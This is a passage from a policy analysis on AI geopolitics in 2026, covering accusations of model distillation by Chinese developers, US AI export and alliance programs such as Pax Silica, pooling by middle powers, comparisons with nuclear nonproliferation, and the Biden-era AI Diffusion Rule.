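In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

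Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by copying. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, credited the model's original architecture and a training technique that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as training normally gets from 40 trillion (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Another employee, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record, because K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable 5 (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

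Xia's timeline starts on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after the export-control order, but the model had also been on sale from 9 to 12 June. Two weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough to add some of Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, especially for a company that can switch targets as fast as MiniMax did. Xia's joke is therefore a better argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5 than against the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 at all.

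### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The company, which has long supported export controls, also says the campaigns strengthen the case for them because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The chip argument is reasonable for reinforcement learning but much weaker for imitation, which by the arithmetic above needs about 43,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 1,000 H100s.

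The security agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, is hard to reconcile with the numbers. The agencies cite billions of distilled tokens, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Distillation can still be important, because a small amount of very good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. But distilled data can't replace the earlier training, the engineers or the chips.

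The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens and 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost $4,500. Anthropic may have missed some exchanges, and DeepSeek also used other companies' models. Even so, the main cost missing from the published figure is probably that of the research DeepSeek avoided, which is much harder to estimate.

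Some of the advisory's details are careless. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was out by then, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but then their dates would be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. They say Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3 but don't say how much.

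Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers had already said the accusation against K3 lacked evidence. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, attacked K3 for undermining the business of frontier developers but accepted that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

The ranking of the accused companies is also slight evidence against the strong claim. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's models lead the open-weight field. But Anthropic's figures cover only its own models and the accounts it caught, and a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than many others. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the accused companies are in a position to do.

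Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months and a good deal of research on particular skills, while most of their models' ability comes from their own training. Other states already benefit indirectly. A ministry that downloads a Kimi model gets whatever Moonshot learned from Claude, without querying Claude itself. If American companies managed to stop distillation, open-weight models would probably fall further behind the frontier, and so would the states that rely on them.

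### What the American response means for other customers

The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. Anthropic is working on similar measures and says it wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers.

Providers may find it difficult to distinguish copying from legitimate large-scale use. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests, concentrated on a narrow task and spread over many accounts. A tax authority whose 5,000 officials all use the same template to check returns would produce much the same pattern. If the provider blocked the authority by mistake, the authority would know and could complain, but if the provider quietly gave it worse answers, it might rely on them for months. A government that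 buys hosted access for large-scale work should therefore tell the provider what it plans to do, and regularly test the model on cases where it already knows the answer.

Distillers can also bypass the provider by buying records of other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct campaigns, and reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. If the United States did so by sanctioning Moonshot or Alibaba, a bank in Singapore that used their models might have to replace those models or risk its business with the United States.

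## Alliances, blocs and pooling among middle powers

The UAE negotiated for its chips alone, as Kenya would in signing its cloud contract, but states can also deal with suppliers as a group. Some join a bloc led by Washington or Beijing in the hope of better terms. Others try to share the cost of models and computers among middle powers, which are countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany that have money and industry but can't match the United States or China in AI.

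### What a bloc adds to a purchase

Kenya could order the chips for its $150 million nationwide assistant without belonging to any bloc, but membership might improve the deal. The US Commerce Department could review Kenya's licence application ahead of others. An American government bank could guarantee the loan, and if that cut the interest rate by two percentage points, Kenya would save about $3 million in the first year. Common security rules would also allow a data centre that met them once to take equipment from any supplier in the bloc.

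A bloc might also make a cut-off less likely. If the United States withdrew a service from one member, the others would wonder whether they were next, and some would start buying elsewhere. But they would react this way only if the supplier had broken a clear promise. A declaration that promises only "cooperation" is hard to break, so it gives members little protection.

### The American AI Exports Program

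In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the resulting American AI Exports Program, groups of companies put together "full-stack" packages. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the layers as AI hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular kinds of work. US officials then offer foreign buyers what the Commerce Department calls a "menu" of packages.

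Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected.

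On 16 November, the department designated the first 33 consortia under the program, by then called the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, and some lead several. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) explains that a designated consortium gets access to government support but no export contract.

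One package comes from the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes it as a set of AI agents that run on Salesforce's cloud and use models from Salesforce and other developers. A Kenyan ministry that chose it would still have to agree a price and pay it. If the ministry wanted only chips, it could use the program's second phase, which opened on 30 November and lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

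The support is mostly conditional. Designated packages get faster export-control reviews, diplomatic help and priority referrals for federal financing, but neither a faster review nor a referral guarantees approval. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the two government lenders likely to finance the program can provide about $305 billion over six years. That is about $51 billion a year, which must also cover roads, power stations and the lenders' other projects. One of them, the Export-Import Bank, has signalled that it may put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals.

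The program also restricts what a package can contain. According to GPPi, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be US-made, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Since TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in Taiwan, meeting the 51% threshold depends largely on how the department counts chips that Nvidia designs in California. A foreign "national champion" can lead one layer of a package, but only in its own country and with special permission. For example, France's Mistral could supply the model in a package for France.

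No consortium may use open-weight models from China. Kenya could presumably still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it separately, but the company that installed its data centre couldn't include it in the package. If the package needed an open-weight model as a fallback, the best American option would be Ergo, which is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. This is a serious risk in Europe and the Gulf, since American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025, according to IFP. Government help could matter more in countries where Chinese suppliers are strong or private lenders are nervous, but it can't create demand. IFP cites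 a 1-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. It would have used 250 times as much power as the nationwide assistant.

IFP recommends that the program offer American-run cloud services to countries that aren't close allies, partly because customers tend to stay with them and the provider can revoke access. A buyer would regard both as risks. GPPi adds that Washington could make access to restricted chips or models conditional on buying the rest of the stack from American companies. A full-stack package is convenient for a state with few engineers, but it puts every layer under the control of one supplier state.

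### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Its founding members signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that it had 24 members by late June, and Brookings gave the same number in September. The members included the EU, though France had at first opposed joining. A wider group of 35 countries endorsed a separate US statement on AI opportunity, which asks governments to promote AI rather than restrict it.

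The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). At the June summit he announced Pax Pass, a system to speed up shipments of valuable AI equipment, starting in Panama.

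Pax Silica has less money behind it than the announcements suggest. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Divided equally among 24 members, $250 million would be about $10 million each, less than a quarter of the cost of Kenya's training run. The department also sought bidders for a cargo-checking system in Panama worth up to $50 million, apparently the same project as Pax Pass, but as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner.

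On 15 November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They proposed five working groups, including ones on adopting advanced AI and on technology security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort to prevent unauthorised transfers and misuse. The EU and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica but did not sign.

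Signing did not give these states a right to American chips. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises Qatar chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars, but under a separate agreement between the two governments. The UAE's exemption in July also came from a rule written for that country alone.

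Membership in Pax Silica may still bring less visible benefits, such as early warning of new controls or easier meetings with American officials. Qatar and the UAE might have found it harder to get their chips if they had stayed out. But the evidence so far suggests that the US government decides about chips country by country, separately from Pax Silica.

Members can also face political opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. China also objects, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

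### China's organisation and membership of both camps

China launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It is unclear what they have received from it so far. Members don't need it to get the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and China has few AI chips to spare. The organisation could still offer training, finance or a say in technical standards. Governments that Washington has mostly ignored may also value membership in itself.

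| Initiative | What exists by early December 2026 | What members or buyers can only hope for |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | 33 packages for officials to offer | Quick licences, loans and lower prices |
| Pax Silica | Signed declarations and regular meetings | Money from the planned fund, faster shipments and better access to chips |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A body with 29 founding members | Training, finance and influence over standards |

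Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and also signed up to Pax Silica. On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would make it difficult to take part in both. According to Brookings, the draft is addressed to the 35 countries that endorsed the AI opportunity statement. It says that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment, not a membership subscription, and that a country can't combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

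The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when or whether the department would send it. The department declined to comment. Brookings still described it as a draft on 8 September. The draft therefore shows what some American officials were considering, but not that Kazakhstan had to choose.

The officials' worry is understandable, because Washington won't want a Pax Silica member to pass Beijing any plans the members share for protecting chip supplies. But a member can keep one organisation's secrets while attending another's meetings, and export controls already cover the chips themselves. Kazakhstan also has good reason to want both memberships, because neither bloc has promised enough to make up for losing the other. IFP expects larger countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to hedge for similar reasons.

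The United States applied similar pressure during Trump's first term, when it urged other countries to keep Chinese equipment out of their 5G networks. GPPi says the results were mixed. Chinese AI may be harder to keep out than network equipment, because engineers can download open-weight models without government approval.

Brookings is more concerned about the draft letter's wording than about Kazakhstan. The letter never mentions China, so Washington could also object to a joint project between, for example, Japan and Germany. That reading is possible but somewhat strained, since the project would have to both duplicate Pax Silica and make demands on its members that conflict with American ones. But Washington would decide whether the project met those conditions, which is a problem for Japan and Germany.

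### Pooling without the superpowers

In April 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere announced a partnership with the German company Aleph Alpha. Goldman reports in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (2026) that Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing. This is a deal between companies, though governments that want a non-American supplier could become important customers. Renting the chips for one frontier training run in late 2026 would cost nearly $7 billion at the price used earlier, so $600 million would pay for less than a tenth of a run. Neither company makes chips, so they will almost certainly depend on American ones.

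A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments will join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that approach, but the statement fairly describes what most middle powers are doing.

Japan's Noetra has a narrower purpose. A government agency selected it to develop models for robots and other machines, and 44 companies and organisations have invested, according to Brookings. Sony, Honda, SoftBank and NEC are among those working on the research. Japan's advantage is its factory data, but competing companies are reluctant to share it with each other. Federated training would let them train a shared model while keeping the raw data in their own factories. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a central computer, which combines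 them and sends out an improved model.

Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each were only as fast as the older Blackwell chips, they would match about 69,000 H100s and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in seven months. That is a large cluster for a robotics project, but it depends entirely on American export policy. Noetra expects its first major model around the 2028 fiscal year and its main robotics model around 2030.

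South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project pools resources within one country. The government supports several groups of Korean companies, which compete to build the best model. The approach has produced results. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Competition also keeps the government from relying on a single company that might fail. But splitting the money and chips among several teams leaves each with less than a single team would get, and all of them still depend on American processors.

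The EU's gigafactory plan spreads money across even more places. In February 2025, the EU spoke of €20 billion for the gigafactories. The July 2026 tender offers at most €10 billion in public funds, about half from the EU and half from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will bring the total to €30 billion. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, €30 billion would buy about 0.9 gigawatts. Split equally among seven sites, that would be about 130 megawatts each, less than Stargate UAE's first phase.

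Splitting the programme this way makes political sense because member states compete to host the sites. But a split programme, like the dispersed campus in the UAE, is better suited to running models than to training very large ones. The first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028, and they too will depend on American processors unless European or other alternatives improve greatly by then.

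Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X to show what makes pooling work. Airbus was a company with its own money, someone responsible for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, meant to create a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. By this test, Noetra looks more like Airbus than the gigafactories do. It has investors, a defined product and a timetable, though it still needs customers.

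### Three strategies and an overnight cut-off

Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI under several long-term contracts and keep modest capacity at home. Governments would negotiate framework agreements with the main developers, covering their own use and the terms for private companies. They would spread the computing across local data centres, the Gulf, Norway and elsewhere. He supports a few secure domestic data centres for national security and would keep a weaker developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies. But he warns against treating such a developer as a future frontier company, because governments would then keep funding it and make their officials use worse products to protect it.

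Chatham House considers four options: aligning, specialising, sharing and hedging. The first two are the clearest alternatives to Leicht's approach. A state that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for better access and lower costs. Chatham House's example is the UAE, which gave up hopes of technological independence but used its money and energy to get good terms. A state that specialises becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, the maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The state would then trade what it makes for guaranteed access to models or computing power.

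Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool the things that need scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and no single country could block major decisions. Governments would also promise to buy the results. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so 1% would be €20 billion, twice the public money for the AI gigafactories. Most public purchasing has nothing to do with AI, but hospitals, railways and power grids will buy a good deal of AI in the coming years.

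Suppose that on a Friday evening the US government orders all American developers to stop serving hosted models to one of these countries, with no end date. Such an order would be broader than the June 2026 order, which affected two models from one company.

Leicht's import contracts would help little that weekend if all the suppliers were American. Spreading the computing across countries wouldn't help either, since an American company has to obey the order in Norway as well as in Virginia. Leicht accepts that no state can avoid this risk completely. The country would have to rely on its domestic data centres and fallback developer. If it had already built its software to switch between models, the most important offices could be working again on Monday with an older or weaker model. Most private companies would have to wait or find their own substitute.

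An aligned country would be in the worst position, because it had trusted the government that cut it off. A good agreement might have promised notice or consultation, and breaking that promise would embarrass the US government, but the country's patent examiners would still have no model. The UAE would be better off than most aligned states, because G42 could run an open-weight model on its own chips. Chatham House itself advises aligned states to keep enough technical staff that they can leave the arrangement if the terms get worse.

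A country that specialises in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines, could threaten to retaliate against an order cutting off its access to foreign AI. But those machines can't replace the AI it would lose, so the strategy succeeds only if the threat prevents the order or gets it reversed.

Under the Brookings plan, a coalition might have a shared model running on its own computers by the early 2030s, and members could move their work to it within days of a cut-off. They would have to agree who got capacity first, which could be contentious if the cut-off affected only one of them. None of this exists in 2026, so a member that was cut off now would have to download an open-weight model like everyone else. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback and stockpiling chips.

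The modest domestic part of Leicht's plan offers the best value for this emergency. Kenya's $150 million data centre, for example, could keep the assistant running on an open-weight model. The Brookings plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. That plan would make more sense as protection against years of unreliable supply than against a single weekend's disruption. A middle power could start with Leicht's domestic measures and join the Brookings plan if other governments commit substantial funds.

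### Chip equipment and memory as bargaining power

Middle powers control some things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japan supplies wafers, materials and production equipment. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. If any of these supplies stopped for long enough, Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell.

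The delay before such bans take effect is a serious weakness. A ban on new lithography machines would leave existing factories running, so it might take a year or more to noticeably reduce the supply of AI chips. A ban on memory would work faster, because every new AI processor needs some, but American companies could use up their stocks first. By contrast, a country that lost access to its hosted models would feel the effects the same day.

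Retaliation would also hurt the country that tried it, as well as others. ASML's most important customer is TSMC, so a Dutch ban aimed at Washington would hit Taiwan first. If South Korea retaliated, its memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and their American competitor Micron would gladly take them. Washington could respond by delaying chip licences or imposing tariffs. Its export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence.

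The June 2026 order gives some idea of how much these positions are worth. Washington included the Netherlands and South Korea despite their importance to the chip industry, though the order ended too soon for either country to retaliate, even if they had wanted to.

Leicht and Brookings disagree about how to use this power. Leicht wants middle powers to exploit their bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together. Brookings thinks open threats would provoke a confrontation that middle powers should avoid, and hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint. The June order is evidence against relying on restraint, but the likely damage from retaliation is a reason not to make threats.

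Chatham House's idea of exchanging specialised supplies for guaranteed access is more promising because the bargaining takes place before any crisis. The Netherlands could ask, for example, for 90 days' notice before Washington withdrew a hosted model from Dutch users. That would give a ministry time to switch and Washington a clear promise to keep. But such deals can be fragile. Leicht praises Britain's technology agreement with the United States as a good model but notes that it has stalled.

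Supplier countries would have a stronger position if they acted together, since Washington could replace one of them more easily than all of them. Elcano argues that the lack of a common European chip policy reduces the continent's bargaining power. A company can also use its position to invest, without threatening anyone. ASML, which holds Europe's strongest place in the supply chain, led a $2 billion funding round for Mistral, so some of its profits now support a European model developer.

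Kenya has no equivalent of ASML and no memory-chip industry, so its best bargaining point is that the United States and China both want it as a customer. GPPi names Kenya, along with Brazil and Indonesia, as a likely target of the American export program because Chinese companies already have a strong presence there. Kenya can use this competition to ask for a lower price, the right to run any model on the hardware and a copy of its data in a form that other systems can read. It should ask before signing, because once its ministries depend on a full-stack package, the supplier will know what leaving would cost them.

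## What controls on the spread of AI can achieve

A supplier can also make demands before a deal. It might ask Kenya to promise not to use the technology for weapons or pass it on. Governments have traded nuclear technology on such terms for more than half a century, and many proposals for controlling AI draw on that experience.

### The nuclear bargain

A plant built to enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most reactors and about 90% for a weapon. A state can also reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium for bombs.

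Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) points out that this can include enrichment and reprocessing plants. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

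The main exporting countries also coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group on what they sell and on what conditions, but they don't always agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that in 2004 President George W. Bush asked the group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. The proposal failed, and the Obama administration tried instead to write limits into some of its agreements with individual countries.

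### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Trained scientists and working reactors make a later weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting to a government that feels threatened. Because the effect extended even to help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, Fuhrmann concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof".

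Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to him in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, which complicates any study of this kind. Some of the agreements may therefore be a result of that ambition rather than its cause.

In the main later reply, Miller found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than others to pursue weapons, and those that did pursue them were not significantly more likely to succeed. Of the more than 15 countries that have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began after starting an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). With so few cases, the lack of a significant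 difference is only moderate evidence that none exists.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. A country that buys reactors from foreign firms gives intelligence agencies purchases, sites and scientists to watch. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may need foreign fuel and parts.

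The two findings could both be right if knowledge raises the risk and dependence on a supplier lowers it. A country can gain knowledge without becoming dependent by signing an agreement and sending students abroad but never building a power station. Applied to AI, this would make hosted access and regular chip deliveries safer for the supplier than training courses and published weights. That inference is speculative, but it fits with what a supplier can see and stop on each route.

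Dependence on a supplier restrains a buyer only if the buyer can't easily switch to another. Miller cites research suggesting that competition among nuclear suppliers can set off a "race to the bottom" in export standards. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, he warns that as the American nuclear industry shrinks, the United States is less able to use trade to enforce its rules.

### How AI differs from uranium

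| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium for every bomb | A great many chips to train a model, but few to run a copy |
| Copying | Each weapon needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy them almost for free |
| Detection | Inspectors can visit plants and measure material | Satellites can find large data centres but can't see what they compute |
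| Dual use | Reactor fuel and bomb material differ measurably | The same model finds software flaws for defenders and attackers |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own the models and profit from wide use |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but they are scarce only for those training a large model. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, fits on 38 H100s at one byte per parameter. Chip controls can therefore stop most states from training a frontier model, but they can't stop anyone determined from running one.

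The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or check what a model is for, so nuclear-style safeguards no longer suffice. This is true of the model, but a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to these later steps in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, whichever model a customer has used. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step, so defenders have to repair the software.

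AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material, which an inspector can identify as reactor fuel or bomb material with an instrument. No instrument can distinguish a bank searching its own network for flaws from a criminal searching the same network, since both may type the same request. AI is also harder to limit because companies own it. Washington and Moscow could agree to limit weapons that they owned, but a limit on AI has to bind companies such as Anthropic, which sells access, and Moonshot, which attracts customers by giving its models away.

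The comparison with nuclear technology weakens further over time because the computing power needed for a given AI task falls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but an AI task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

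AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. This criticism is mostly fair when applied to inspections and material limits. The nuclear record is more useful as evidence about bargaining, because a few nuclear suppliers also tried to set conditions for many buyers.

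### What a supplier can see and undo

| Route | Where a supplier can apply control | Whether it can see evasion | Whether it can undo access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Account checks and filters | Often, unless customers hide behind resellers | Yes, within hours |
| Imported chips | Export licences and site checks | Sometimes, but smugglers can move chips | Only by refusing new deliveries |
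| Rented compute | The cloud company and whoever sells it chips | Partly, because shell companies can hide the user | Yes, except for weights the customer has downloaded |
| Open-weight models | The developer, before it publishes | No | No |
| Skilled people | Visas and deemed-export rules | Rarely | No |
| Stolen weights | The developer's own security | Sometimes, often too late | No |
| Distillation | Account checks and limits on use | Often, if the copying is on a large scale | Only future answers |
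| Alliances and pooling | The terms of joint projects | Depends on what members disclose | Shared services yes, shared weights no |

A supplier has the most control over what stays on its own machines, less over chips, and the least over weights and knowledge that have left those machines.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall them once they are published, and American policy has mostly left them alone. The White House excluded them from its voluntary testing framework of August 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so officials review only models that a company could still withdraw. Including American open-weight models would have a limited effect while Chinese developers publish better ones.

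### The shortest open route

Suppose that a frontier model can break into a well-defended company network, and that governments want to keep this ability away from everyone else. Each route gives others the ability after some lag. The ability stays contained only until the fastest open route delivers it. If the open routes have lags L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, the containment time T is the smallest of them:

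T = min(L₁, L₂, L₃, …)

Suppose, for illustration, that an equally capable open-weight model appears after 6 months, that a state with imported chips and an experienced team could train its own in 12 months, and that a state that first had to build a team would need 24.

| Routes that governments close | Months until the ability spreads |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The 24-month route | 6 |
| The 12-month and 24-month routes | 6 |
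| The 6-month route | 12 |
| The 6-month and 12-month routes | 24 |

Closing both slower routes could take years of diplomacy and would not extend containment while anyone can download the ability after six months. Delaying open-weight publication, the fastest route, by three months extends containment to nine months, but delaying it by ten months extends containment only to 12, because the state with imported chips has the ability by then.

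Hosted access lets customers use a new model on the day of its release, but it doesn't count as an open route to a dangerous ability as long as the provider's filters block that ability. When someone finds a way past the filters, the lag in obtaining the ability drops to zero until the provider repairs them.

Each kind of user also needs a separate calculation. A criminal gang can download a model but can't build a data centre, so it could never use the 12-month and 24-month routes. If governments managed to close the open-weight route, the gang might have to wait much longer than 12 months.

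Restricting one route can also affect another. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which they train on scarce chips and partly on answers from American models. If chip controls and account checks delayed those developers by two months, the open-weight lag would rise from six months to eight for every country. Denying chips to Kenya would have no such effect, because Kenya doesn't publish frontier models. The case for keeping chips from China is therefore much stronger than for keeping them from recipient states, except where those states would rent the chips to Chinese companies.

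Uncertainty is a further, smaller reason to close slower routes. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a thief steals the weights and leaks them after three months, and that containment lasts six months if no theft occurs. The expected containment time is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4 months. Perfect security at the developer would raise it to six months, a gain of about 18 days. That is worth having if the security is cheap, but it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

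A new AI ability stays contained for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match it. The measured lag runs from about three months to more than six, depending on the task.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that was the fullest attempt to control the spread of AI. It covered chips, model weights and, indirectly, cloud services, for every country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls it perhaps "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

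In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department tried to ration advanced models instead of simply banning their export. Government experts had concluded that these models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. But the department also expected large benefits for health care, education and food supplies if trustworthy users ran the models securely.

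| Group | Members | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and partners, including Japan, Britain and much of Western Europe | No limit for companies based there |
| Everyone else | Most states, including Kenya, the UAE and Poland | About 50,000 H100s per country, with exceptions |
| Embargoed destinations | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran | A presumption of denial |

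The exceptions for the large middle group mattered as much as the limit. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the country's limit. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could double its limit to 100,000 chips. A local company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. American and allied cloud companies could get separate approval to build data centres in many countries.

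The 2,100 current chips for Kenya's nationwide assistant would have counted as about 5,000 H100s, a tenth of the country's limit. Officials would normally have approved an order within the limit. Once a country had used up its allocation, they would have switched to a policy of denial, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The chip limits were generous for using AI but tight for training it. A country with 50,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a company with 320,000 chips would need 45 days. If frontier runs have since grown tenfold, the country would now need eight years to complete one and the company 15 months. The rule would therefore have kept most frontier training in the United States and allied countries, which was one of its stated aims.

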